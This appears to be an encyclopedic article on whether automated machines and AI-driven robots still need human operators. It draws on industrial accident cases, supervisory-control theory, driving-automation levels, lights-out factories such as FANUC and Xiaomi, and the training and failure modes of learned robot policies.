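# Whether robots and other AI-controlled machines need human operators

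## What human operators do in automated systems

A human operator is a person who controls, supervises or assists a machine while it works, either beside it or from a distance. Automation began to take over parts of that work around the 1940s. It is now common in factories, process plants and aircraft, and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to road vehicles and to robots that learn their tasks from data. People still set up these machines, watch them, free them when they jam, repair them and bear the legal consequences when someone gets hurt. Whether a machine needs a human operator depends on which part of this work is meant and on what "needs" means. A person may be there because the machine would fail without one, because a person costs less than more engineering, or because a law requires it.

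### A welding cell stops

Ajin USA makes car parts for Hyundai and Kia at a plant in Cusseta, Alabama. On one of its lines, robots in a row of gated enclosures called cells pick up pieces of dashboard, weld them together and move them on. OSHRC's *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a ruling by a judge of the federal commission that hears employers' challenges to workplace-safety citations, describes in unusual detail what happens when a cell stops.

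In a robotic welding cell, sensors detect whether a part is in position. Welding dust sticks to them, and a dirty sensor can halt the cell even when every robot works. A machine operator then has to clean it. Under the plant's written procedure, she puts the robots on hold at a control panel, switches them to manual mode and opens a gate whose interlock deactivates them. She hangs her own lock on the gate so that no one can shut it and restart the cell while she is inside. Then she removes the part, wipes the top of the sensor with her hand, leaves and takes her lock off. Workers also go in for other reasons, such as replacing the robots' worn welding tips. They turn off the water, remove the old tips with a pipe wrench and put in new ones.

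On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped machinery in one of these cells, and several people, including two supervisors, went in to look. Nobody had put a lock on the gate. A robot started up and crushed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old operator who had worked there for about three months. She died the next day. Ajin's managers had known for at least two years that supervisors were not enforcing the procedure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, the company pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation, and the court ordered it to pay the statutory maximum fine of $500,000, plus $1 million to Elsea's estate.

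The work around such a cell divides into six jobs. During normal production, people no longer do one of them, which is moving the robot arms from moment to moment.

| Job | What it consists of | In a welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| Moment-to-moment control | Directing each movement as it happens | The robot controller does this in production; a person can take over in manual mode |
| Supervision | Watching the machine run and judging when to step in | Operators and supervisors on the line |
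| Exception handling | Resolving a situation that the machine cannot resolve by itself | Wiping the fouled sensor |
| Maintenance | Servicing and replacing what wears out or breaks | Changing the welding tips |
| Set-up and reprogramming | Preparing the machine for a task, and again when the task changes | Programming the robots' movements |
| Legal responsibility | Answering for harm and for the duty to prevent it | The company, as employer |

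Set-up is easy to overlook because most of it happens before production starts. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes the usual method. An integrator, often an outside firm, first connects the robot to its gripper, sensors and guards. A trained worker then puts the robot in manual mode and programs its task with a teach pendant, a portable control device. During programming, the robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second because the worker may be standing within its reach. Afterwards, the employer must keep checking that conditions still match the original installation. A new model of the part can change how the robot moves, which means repeating some of this work.

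The manual also cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance. Patrick Davison, a standards director at the Robotic Industries Association, makes the same point in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, but he cites OSHA for it, so this adds little independent support. Accident records show which tasks bring people within reach of a robot, but they are a poor measure of how much labour it needs, since a job can be both short and dangerous.

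### One job can go while the others stay

At Ajin, controllers moved the robot arms and people did everything else. Better equipment would reduce the human work to varying degrees. Self-diagnosis, which OSHA credits with large cuts in downtime, can identify a failed sensor, but a worker still has to wipe it. Self-cleaning sensors would eliminate that task, but workers would still have to replace worn tips. Even if the machines changed their own tips, they would still need a programmer when Hyundai redesigned the dashboard.

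The driverless taxi company Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it uses no remote drivers and that its remote staff do not continuously monitor vehicles. They respond when a vehicle's software requests information, and the software can use or reject their advice. If the company's description is accurate, people no longer control or continuously supervise these taxis, but they still handle exceptions. One team also coordinates with emergency responders and manages what happens after a collision. Better driving would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

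Legal responsibility differs somewhat from the other five jobs because a company can hold it. American workplace law puts its main duties on the employer, and in the Ajin case the company pleaded guilty. A plant with nobody on the floor would still have an owner with duties to visiting repair crews. So the need for someone to be legally responsible for a machine is not, by itself, a reason to station a person beside it.

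### Supervisory control

For several decades, engineers have studied what people do once a computer controls a machine's movements, mostly under the name "supervisory control", which is associated with Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, use the term for an arrangement in which a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then, and receives information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. To close the loop, the computer measures the state of the task through sensors, acts on it, and measures again, without waiting for the person. In a looser sense, the term also covers computers that only condense data for a display, or that turn a brief command into detailed actions without checking the result. The name comes from a comparison with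 an office manager, who gives general directions and gets summaries back.

The supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from what happened. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, a serious intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and lessons take longer still to reach the next plan. In a welding plant, the cycle would mean choosing the day's run, loading the program, watching it, clearing a fault, and noticing over some weeks that one sensor fouls more than its neighbours. In his short essay *Automation*, Sheridan counts diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. That seems right for the Ajin case, where several people entered the cell to find out what was wrong before anyone could fix it.

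The cycle divides the work differently from the six jobs. "Intervening" covers both emergency action and maintenance and repair, and the cycle omits legal responsibility. It adds the idea of a hierarchy, in which one supervisor with one computer serves many low-level controllers. The most serious problems do not always go to a person. When an extreme abnormality occurs in a nuclear power plant, Sheridan and Hennessy note, automatic safeguards trigger the first response, such as inserting boron rods, and people take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures themselves.

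Sheridan's essay goes further and claims that automation "has not replaced people and never will". It supports this forecast with little more than his view that people and machines work better together than either does alone. The 1984 report gives two stronger reasons. The first is that people outperform any automatic controller in nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers cannot put the system's goals and behaviour into equations. This reflects the methods of the time. A learned policy, which is a neural network trained on data to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, does not need anyone to write those equations, although it can fail in its own ways. The second reason is that the human supervisor must keep the ability to set subgoals, so the system can never be completely closed. Better technology does not obviously weaken this reason. But a person who sets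 a goal once a month is closer to a customer than to an operator, and the argument does not show that anyone has to sit at the control panel in between.

### Levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work in an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Designers can automate each function to any degree, so a system may be highly automated in one function and less so in another. Earlier scales ranked machines on a single line from manual to fully automatic.

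In production, the welding cell performed all four functions automatically. When dust interfered with its acquisition of information, the cell stopped, even though the other three functions still worked. The operator was needed only where that function had failed, to look and to act by hand. A high average level of automation is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do without people, because the weakest function may decide it. Parasuraman and his co-authors also hold that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can impose new demands for coordination. They therefore judge a design mainly by how well the people in it perform, with the system's reliability and the consequences of its errors among the secondary criteria.

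For road vehicles the usual scale comes from a standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets levels from 0 to 5 according to the role that people and systems play in driving:

- At level 2 the vehicle steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road throughout.
- At level 3 the system does the whole driving task under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. An earlier edition, SAE International's *J3016* (2016), has the system keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request.
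- At level 4 the system must cope with its own failures and bring the vehicle to safety without help.

In terms of the six jobs, the driver supervises at level 2, the person handles exceptions at level 3, and no one needs to take over immediately at level 4. The levels do not specify who repairs the car or who pays for a crash. They describe the role a design assigns to a person, regardless of what that person does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

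Two terms from this standard are useful beyond cars. The operational design domain is the set of places, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, lists geography, traffic, speed and type of road among the possible limits. A robot cell in effect has such a domain too. OSHA describes a robot's movement as predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, and fences and fixtures help to keep them so. A claim that a machine runs alone applies to some domain, and is easier to satisfy when that domain is narrower. People often do the narrowing, as when the operator wipes off the dust and so returns the cell to the conditions its designers assumed.

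The minimal risk condition is the safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, that a machine enters when it cannot continue. This ends the immediate danger but does not resolve the problem that caused the stop, so a person or another machine still has to get things moving again. The machine must also stay stopped until it is safe to restart. Ajin's robot cell had halted before the accident, but it was still dangerous because nothing prevented the robots from starting again.

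The person who resolves an exception may be far away, and the standard distinguishes two kinds of remote work that news reports often confuse. In remote assistance, a distant person answers a machine's question or suggests an action while the machine keeps control. In teleoperation, called remote driving when the machine is a vehicle, the distant person directly controls its movements. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) includes an interview that lists the addition of these terms among the more important changes in that edition. If the connection drops, a teleoperated machine must stop or fall back on an automatic routine, whereas a machine waiting for advice is mainly delayed. Teleoperation also returns moment-to-moment control to a human, so it relocates the operator's job without eliminating it.

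### Technical, economic and legal need

"This machine needs a person" can mean that it cannot work without one, that it is cheaper to run with one, or that the law requires one. These meanings are easily confused, as a dispute over greasing robots shows. OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics*, a training case drawn from litigation against General Motors, describes a worker who entered a robot cage to free a jammed arm without cutting the power. The worker tripped an electric eye, and the robot struck the worker's arm and injected it with grease. The employer argued that locking out the robot would erase its memory and require slow reprogramming. OSHA replied that the employer could have rewired the robot or reloaded its program from another computer, and that difficulty was no exemption from the lockout standard anyway. Those alternatives make the obstacle one of expense rather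 than a technical limit. A court still held that the standard did not apply to this job, because the slow, multi-step start-up and its audible warnings gave anyone inside enough notice.

The evidence on whether a machine technically needs people comes from trials. One successful run without people shows that the machine can operate without them in that domain for that length of time. A failed run is weaker evidence, because a better design might succeed. The trial has to last longer than the usual time between faults and between services, and the count of interventions has to include remote help and any cleanup afterwards. A robot cell that runs unattended all night but takes people a morning to clean still needs human labour.

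Whether a machine needs an operator on economic grounds depends on whether using a person costs less than automating the task. Suppose a sensor fouls *r* times an hour, each cleaning takes *t* hours of a worker paid *w* an hour, and each stop loses output worth *v*. Having people clean the sensor then costs *r*(*tw* + *v*) an hour, and a sensor that never fouls is worth fitting only if it costs less than that. In an invented example with two stops an hour, three minutes of cleaning per stop, a wage of $30 an hour and $20 of lost output per stop, the total is $43 an hour. Only $3 of that is labour, so looking at wages alone can mislead. The calculation assumes that the worker has other work to do between cleanings. An operator who only waits for faults costs the full $30 an hour whether the sensor fouls once or twice, and the plant saves that wage only when faults become rare enough for one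 person to cover several machines, or for nobody to wait at all. Useful evidence would therefore include staffing rosters and the cost of downtime as well as intervention rates.

Statutes, permits and court rulings show whether the law requires an operator, where that person must be, what they must be able to do, and whether the regulator can grant an exemption. Test results cannot settle this, since running even a faultless machine without an operator may be illegal. Some rules only govern how people work around machines. The lockout standard, for example, protects anyone who enters a cell during servicing but does not require anyone to enter. If anything, it gives employers some reason to buy equipment that needs fewer entries, because training, locks, lost production and the risk of penalties like Ajin's make each entry more expensive.

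## How far factories and industrial sites run without people

A lights-out factory is a factory, or part of one, that runs for some period with nobody on the floor. Engineers came close to this long before robots had cameras. Assembly Magazine describes a plant in Milwaukee that could make a car frame every eight seconds and ran almost without a break until 1958. In the mid-1960s, Polaroid opened a lights-out plant in Waltham, Massachusetts, where conveyors and assembly machines made packs of film without anyone touching them. Neither plant used AI. Each made one product in very large numbers, the same way every time, and today's best-known unattended plants still depend on much the same kind of repetitive, high-volume production.

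### How conventional automation replaces an operator

A conventional industrial robot repeats a stored path. It does not search for the part it has to pick up, so engineers use a fixture, a clamp or cradle shaped to the workpiece, to keep the part in the same place every time. A sensor signals when the part has arrived, and the controller starts the next step only if it receives that signal. If the signal is missing, or a step overruns its time limit, the program stops the station and alerts a person, as in the welding cell at Ajin.

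Cameras make fixtures less important. Sprovieri (2012), in *Automation Profiles*, describes how robots pick up loose parts at Drachten in the Netherlands, where Philips assembles electric shavers. A hopper drops a few parts onto a tray, which shakes to spread them out. A camera above it finds the parts that lie the right way round, and a robot picks those up. Nobody has to load each part into a holder, but someone does have to teach the vision system every new part.

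### Fifty stations in a row

Stopping at the first sign of trouble is sensible for one machine and expensive for a long line. Take an invented line of 50 stations in series, where each station passes its work straight to the next and a stop at any of them halts all the others. If each is available 99.5% of the time and they fail independently, the line is available

0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78,

or about 78% of the time. If each station stops once in 200 hours of running, the line stops every 200/50 = 4 hours. The two figures fit together, because a station that stops every 200 hours and is available 99.5% of the time must take about an hour to restore. The 78% is slightly too low, since it lets stations fail while the line stands idle. If idle stations cannot fail, the figure is 1/(1 + 50 × 0.005), or 80%.

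For a lights-out factory, the time until a stop that needs a person matters more. If such stops come at random, on average every *M* hours, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is exp(−*T*/*M*). The table gives that chance for the same line under three assumptions.

| Average time between stops that need a person | 8-hour night | 60-hour weekend | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (each station stops once in 200 hours) | 14% | below 0.001% | practically nil |
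| 80 hours (the same, but the machines clear 95% of stops themselves) | 90% | 47% | 0.01% |
| 400 hours (each station stops once in 20,000 hours) | 98% | 86% | 17% |

A line can therefore be reliable enough to run unattended overnight but far too unreliable to run unattended for months. For the line to have an even chance of running for 30 days without stopping, each of the 50 stations would have to average almost six years between stops.

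All this depends on a faulty station detecting its fault and stopping. In *Working Without Workers*, a press article about lights-out plants, a Mr Sodhi describes a company whose staff arrived in the morning to find things all over the floor, and he says that night wiped out the quarter's profit.

Engineers have two main ways to keep such a line running more of the time. One is to add buffers, which are stores of half-finished parts between stations that let the downstream station keep working while the upstream one is down. Four buffers would divide the 50 stations into five groups of ten. Each group would be available about 95% of the time, and if the buffers were large enough to outlast any repair, the whole line would come close to that figure. But on a line that makes 600 units an hour, a buffer has to hold 600 units to cover a one-hour repair. Buffers also don't reduce the number of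 faults, so the repair crew has as much work as before.

Redundancy does more to keep a line running unattended. Suppose the plant installs two of every station and runs both, and either can carry the full load. During an eight-hour night, each station has about a 4% chance of stopping, and the chance that both stations in a given pair stop is about 0.15%. The whole line then has a 93% chance of running until morning, compared with 14% for single stations. But the plant has to buy 100 stations instead of 50, and the morning crew will find about four of them out of order on average, so redundancy moves human work from night to day and adds to it.

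### FANUC: unattended machining

FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, has the most famous lights-out plant. The usual claim, which can be traced to the company and its suppliers, is that robots there build other robots for up to 30 days without people. *Direct input and output system* (Kusuda, 2008) describes FANUC's "720 h unattended continuous manufacturing system", based on an interview with Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric, who created its material-handling system. Since 720 hours is exactly 30 days, the number looks more like a design capacity than a measured run time. Design World quotes Gary Zywiol, a vice president of FANUC's American robot business, as saying that the company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights.

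FANUC's current claims about its own plants are narrower. Its *Introduction of Factories* describes unmanned operation "for long hours, including nights and weekends" only for the machining of parts. Assembly is a mix of automated and shared work. At the factory for Robodrill machine tools, robots assemble the tool changers by themselves, but people work alongside collaborative robots on the spindles. Workers and robots also jointly assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's moulding machines. Another FANUC page, *Factories*, also mentions long hours of unmanned machining but gives no number of days. At the plant where robots make robots, there are four workers per shift, according to Tilley's McKinsey article *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the robot factory FANUC started up in 1981 already ran one or two shifts out of three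 without human attendance.

The series arithmetic helps explain why machining came first. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes many separate cells, each with machine tools and robots, connected to an automatic warehouse that acts as a large buffer, so a lathe that stops in one cell does not halt the others. If each of 50 independent cells stopped on average once in 200 hours and nobody restarted them, about 48 would still be running after an eight-hour night. Only one or two would be running after 30 days, so even this layout would need far more reliable machines to run unattended for a month.

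FANUC rebuilt that factory in 2024 and automated some of the set-up as well, including changing the jaws that grip a workpiece in a lathe and supplying cutting fluid. It also improved the ventilation to make the air as safe for people as in an ordinary assembly plant, which suggests that it expects people to work inside.

FANUC's sheet-metal factory, which makes cabinets for robot controllers, shows how long it can take to remove the remaining faults. *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes the first building, from 2000, as the company's first attempt to fully automate cabinet production, and says minor stoppages left room for improvement. For the second building, in 2011, engineers changed the layout, added buffers and gave the robots built-in vision. The third, in 2016, got more automatic inspection. When FANUC renewed the first building from 2022, it replaced some cabled devices with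 wireless ones, because cables caused trouble, and installed equipment that cleans the dies. After more than two decades of this work, FANUC, which makes the robots itself, states its goal as running for long hours "with minimal staff".

### Xiaomi: one phone a second, or every three, or every six

In 2024, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi began mass production at its phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing. Articles about the factory differ on how fast it makes phones and whether anyone works there.

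The fastest production rate reported for Xiaomi's phone factory is one phone a second. Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories* repeats this figure and says there are no humans on the floor. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* traces the figure to Xiaomi's marketing and calls it an exaggeration, which the factory's reported capacity confirms. Shi (2024), in *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*, reports that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, gave the capacity as 10 million phones a year, or one every 3.2 seconds even if the factory never stops. Shi also cites a figure from the Xinhua news agency of up to 30,000 phones a day, or one every 2.9 seconds.

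Journalists who have since visited give a third figure, one phone every six seconds (Chiang, 2025, *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds*; Zhakiyanova, 2026, *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory*). That is 600 an hour, or 5.3 million a year if production never stops. Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, attributes the 600 an hour to a single production line 310 metres long. Two lines at that speed would be enough for 10 million phones a year, and the 11 phone lines that Lei announced would make about 58 million. Most likely, one line makes a phone every six seconds and the whole factory averages one every three seconds, with most lines running slower or part of the time. However, Zhakiyanova gives 600 an hour for the whole plant, which is too slow to produce 10 million a year.

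The claim that nobody works at Xiaomi's factory comes from a change in wording. Lei said in a video that Xiaomi had automated 100% of the "key processes". New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported this as a factory with no humans on its production lines, although it also mentions a small number of people in a control room. Xiaomi puts overall automation at 81%. None of these reports defines that percentage, but if it refers to production steps, of which Schmidt counts more than 200, people still carry out about 40 of them.

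About 220 people work on the line, according to both Schmidt and Zhakiyanova. Zhakiyanova writes that they inspect phones, step in when something goes wrong and are responsible for quality. Schmidt saw people cleaning camera lenses under a microscope in a clean room. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines that mount them on circuit boards and carry finished phones to the packaging equipment. Some of this work is skilled, but some is lifting and loading between machines, and several companies are now trying humanoid robots for this kind of job.

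Schmidt also reports a comparison with a conventional factory, where about 450 people on a 600-metre line made 300 phones an hour. If both headcounts refer to people at work at the same time, labour per phone fell from 90 minutes to 22, which is much more believable than a factory without workers. The visits are good evidence that people work at Changping, but weak evidence of how many, because Schmidt came at Xiaomi's invitation and both the baseline and the figure of 220 appear to come from the company. It is also unclear whether the 220 covers one shift or several, and how many people the other lines employ.

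### Philips: nine workers or several dozen

Articles usually describe Philips's shaver plant as having 128 robots and nine people. Tilley calls the nine "production workers", whereas Machine Design's *Full Automation* (2023) describes them as quality-assurance workers. *Shining a Light on the Lack of Fully Automated "Dark Factories"*, by the American engineering contractor Gray, puts the number of people on site at fewer than ten. None of the three sources explains who counted or what the count included.

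*Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (Markoff, 2012), a New York Times article by a reporter who visited the plant, puts the staff working alongside the 128 robot arms at "several dozen workers per shift". That was about a tenth of the workforce at Philips's plant in Zhuhai, China, where people assembled shavers by hand. Even three dozen workers would mean fewer than four robots per person, not the 14 that Tilley calculates. The figure of nine workers may come from the nine assembly lines for three-head shavers that Sprovieri describes at the same plant, with one quality worker per line, but this is a guess. Markoff's figure is more trustworthy for 2012, and even it implies a cut of about 90% in assembly labour compared with the Chinese plant.

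Both numbers are out of date. AutomatykaOnline's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers*, a supplier's text, mentions 200 robots. NL Times' *Philips announce plans to cut 400 jobs at Drachten factory* reports 1,700 employees at Drachten, but that covers the whole site, which also makes electric toothbrushes and has a development centre. The planned job cuts are also weak evidence about automation, because Philips is moving the production of baby bottles and pacifiers to Indonesia and to an outside supplier.

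### Variety, changeovers and the last worker

Drachten also shows how product variety affects an automated line. Philips sold some 600 shaver models when Sprovieri wrote, and the mix changed almost daily. For a new part, the supplier said, workers only had to pour it into the feeder and spend a few minutes teaching the vision system. *Consumer goods sector*, from the European factory research association EFFRA, describes the lines as fast and efficient, but made rigid by the measures that keep the process stable. The order of the steps cannot change, and parts may differ only slightly in shape. Both accounts can be true if the 600 models have similar parts and are assembled in the same order. Engineers would have to rework the line for a shaver that needed a different order.

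Automation World's *Fully automated factories approach reality* presents IBM's keyboard factory in Texas as totally lights-out, although engineers and technicians remained on site. According to Gray, the factory closed because its robots were too inflexible to handle variations in the product line.

Faster changeovers make it easier to vary what a factory produces. Xiaomi told Schmidt that it can convert a line to a new model in ten hours, down from a week. At 600 phones an hour, a ten-hour stop means 6,000 fewer phones, and a full week means about 100,000 fewer. Either loss is manageable for a company that sells millions of one model but too large for one that makes a few thousand of each. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* recommends full lights-out production for a standard product on a fixed schedule, and a "lights-sparse" floor, where only some areas run unattended, for more varied output.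 Siemens sells software for both, so its admission that variety is an obstacle is more credible than its praise of the benefits.

*The last one turns off the lights* (2025), from the organisers of the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair, reports that lights-sparse plants are the main type today, with people coming in for maintenance, set-up, audits and exceptions. This is hard to reconcile with a forecast that Open Magazine attributes to the consultancy Gartner, that 60% of the world's manufacturers would adopt some form of lights-out production by 2026. The magazine names no Gartner report, so the figure is too poorly sourced to use as evidence.

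Cost is often the obstacle to removing the remaining people. Markoff cites a robotics consultant's example in which a $250,000 system replaced two operators who each earned $50,000 a year, and saved $3.5 million over 15 years. Their wages make up $1.5 million of that, and the rest has to come from higher productivity. Such jobs are attractive to automate because an operator repeats the same few movements all day. The last person in a plant instead does dozens of small tasks that each come up rarely. Each task would need its own device, which would save only a few minutes a week. Steve Ward, a general manager at IBM, says in *Working Without Workers* that he and other managers had once imagined assembly with no people, but then found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money".

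When Tesla began building the Model 3 in 2017, Elon Musk wanted a hyper-automated factory, which the company called the "alien dreadnought". Production fell months behind plan. In 2018 Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that did not work and returned some tasks to people. In April of that year Musk wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake. One robot was supposed to lay glass-fibre mats on top of battery packs, but it handled the soft material badly, while people could do it easily. Engineers then tested a car without the mats, found it no noisier, and dropped them.

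Tesla did not give up on automation. According to *Full Automation*, it has said its lines are more than 75% automated, although the factory Musk had planned did not yet exist in 2023. The 2018 episode shows that a rich company with capable engineers could automate more than was profitable, but it does not settle what robots can do now, because the machines of that time did not learn their movements from data.

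### A chemical plant and driverless mine trucks

Process plants avoid some of the difficulties of automating factories because liquids don't need fixtures to hold them in place. Conventional controllers have adjusted valves and temperatures for decades, and people take over where those controllers work poorly. In March 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR announced that an AI system had controlled a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 consecutive days. The system had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while making good use of waste heat. Experienced operators had previously done this by setting the valves by hand. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, and was first trained on a simulator.

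In the 35-day trial at a chemical plant, the AI took over one difficult control task, while staff remained for supervision, maintenance and emergencies. News that an AI "ran" the plant therefore gives too broad an impression, though the trial was a real advance in moment-to-moment control and lasted longer than most. In March 2023 Yokogawa announced that ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, had formally adopted the system after about another year of operation.

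Other sites keep operators who can oversee the machines remotely. Machine Design's *Barely There* reports that Fabco-Air, an American maker of pneumatic parts, has people on call while the shop floor is dark. They can monitor the machining centres from outside the plant on a phone app and decide whether to act.

Mining companies do this on a much larger scale with driverless haul trucks, which carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines and have been in commercial use since 2008. Rio Tinto supervises the trucks at its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. The trucks follow mapped roads using satellite positioning, and a central system assigns their trips. The company controls who may enter the area, much as fences keep people out of a robot cell, and other vehicles carry equipment that reports their position.

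Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a truck with a driver, who needs breaks and shift changes. One truck breaking down does not usually halt the rest of the fleet, so the mine is less vulnerable to single breakdowns than an assembly line, where one stopped machine can halt the others. The mine still needs people on site to operate the excavators that load the trucks and many of the machines that maintain the roads. Mechanics service the fleet, and a technician drives out when a truck stops because of a problem that the controllers in Perth cannot resolve.

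## Robots that learn their tasks, and how often they need help

Much of the work that people still do in automated plants involves objects that vary in position or shape, such as jumbled parts, cables that bend, and crates that stand slightly askew on a trolley. Tesla's mat-laying robot, for example, failed on soft material that people handled easily. Robot makers now hope to automate such jobs with learned policies, which are neural networks that engineers train on examples instead of programming a path. Several companies relying on this method have sent humanoid robots to car plants and warehouses. They more readily publish how many parts the robots moved than how often someone had to help.

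### Training a policy

Training usually begins with teleoperation, in which a person guides the robot through a task using a matching pair of control arms or a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers. A computer records the camera images and the commands sent to the robot. A neural network then learns to predict the commands from the images, a method called imitation learning. For *LA4VLA* (2026), researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks: pressing a named button, putting a book in a named place on a shelf, and setting down a drink in a named cell of a grid.

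Most recent policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a network that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can recognise a cup before it has controlled an arm. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe one built by the American company Physical Intelligence. They took an existing vision-language network with four billion parameters, added a smaller one to generate movements, and trained the result on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. Then they trained it further on demonstrations of each job they wanted it to do. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this further training, done on the robot that will do the work, as the default. So people still have to set up a general model for a new task, although they now do this by demonstrating the task instead of programming it.

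Robots can also practise in simulation. A physics program imitates the robot and its surroundings, and the policy improves by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Yokogawa used for its distillation column. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once, without anyone having to pick up dropped objects. Engineers vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the policy does not depend on details of the simulation. The method works better for walking and handling rigid objects than for handling cloth or liquids, which are hard to simulate accurately. Siemens (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid used NVIDIA's simulation and reinforcement-learning software to develop its HMND 01 robot, which later worked in a Siemens factory.

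A policy that only copies people has two weaknesses. It can hardly do better than the demonstrations, and its errors compound: a slightly misplaced hand produces an image that no demonstration contained, which makes the next command less reliable. Amin and his co-authors therefore let the real robot practise, in a loop of four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, a teleoperator watches and takes over to correct mistakes.
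2. A second network, the value function, learns from all these attempts to estimate how many more time steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts receive a large penalty.
3. The computer grades each action by comparing the estimates before and after it.
4. The policy trains again on all the data, good and bad, with each action marked "positive" or "negative". When the robot goes to work, engineers set the mark to "positive".

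The grade in the third step is called the advantage. Let *V* be minus the estimated number of steps remaining. Over *N* steps, the advantage is

*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*.

Suppose the value function estimates that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 920. The robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50, so *A* = −920 + 1,000 − 50 = 30. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 1,100, *A* = −150. An action counts as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and the teleoperator's corrections always count as positive.

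Robots can learn quickly from this kind of practice. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab report that success on four real tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Human help during practice made learning about 50% more efficient. But practice also takes labour. For their box-folding task, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with a teleoperator ready to intervene. At ten minutes an attempt, the robots practised for about 320 hours, and a person watched for 120 of them. People also labelled the results and reset the scene between attempts.

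### From images to movements

Once trained, the policy runs in a loop without a teleoperator. Physical Intelligence's policy receives images from three cameras, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first generates a short description of the next subtask, such as picking up the cup, and then a sequence of joint and gripper commands, which the arms carry out at 50 a second.

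A robot would move in jerks if it waited at the end of every chunk for the network to calculate the next one. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a remedy called real-time chunking, in which the network plans the next chunk while the current one runs. The network doesn't change the commands that the robot will execute before the new plan is ready, and it fits the rest to them so that the movement stays smooth. The computer doesn't have to be large, since *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a policy that runs 32 times a second on one consumer graphics card. However, the survey warns that researchers measure speed in too many different ways to allow a ranking.

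### Tolerance of variation, and unpredictable failure

A conventional robot goes to a stored position, so the part has to be there. A learned policy chooses each movement from what the cameras show, and if the demonstrations included crates at many angles, it can usually handle an angle between them. *TurboVLA* reports a direct test of this in simulation on 50 tasks, with 100 attempts at each task in both clean scenes and scenes with randomized features such as lighting and clutter. The policy succeeded in 88.0% of attempts in the clean scenes and 88.1% in the randomized ones. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates the variations in the benchmark, but the simulation doesn't include wear or dirt on the gripper.

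The tasks in that average had very different success rates. The policy adjusted a bottle correctly in every clean trial but put a can in a basket in only 72%. An engineer could hardly have predicted that gap from the task descriptions. For a conventional cell, engineers can list most of the conditions for success in advance and fit a sensor for each, so that the cell stops when a signal is missing. A learned policy works without such a list and generates a movement for every image, including images unlike anything in its training data. Nothing in the basic method makes it stop when a scene is unfamiliar.

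Some failures therefore look like normal work. In one experiment by Amin and colleagues, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often left it facing down. The robot finished its movements either way, so a timer or a check for missed steps would not have revealed the mistake. Two more rounds of practice, with 600 attempts each, raised success to 97%, which shows that engineers can remove a particular fault once they know about it. But someone first had to notice the collar, and the factory still needs a separate inspection step or a person to catch the faults that remain.

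### What a success rate measures

Amin and colleagues report success rates above 90% on their main tasks, except for folding varied laundry. For varied laundry and espresso, the final policy more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version that had learned from demonstrations but not from practice on the robot. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are long runs for a learned policy, but the company measured them itself, and it used two arms fixed in place rather than a walking robot.

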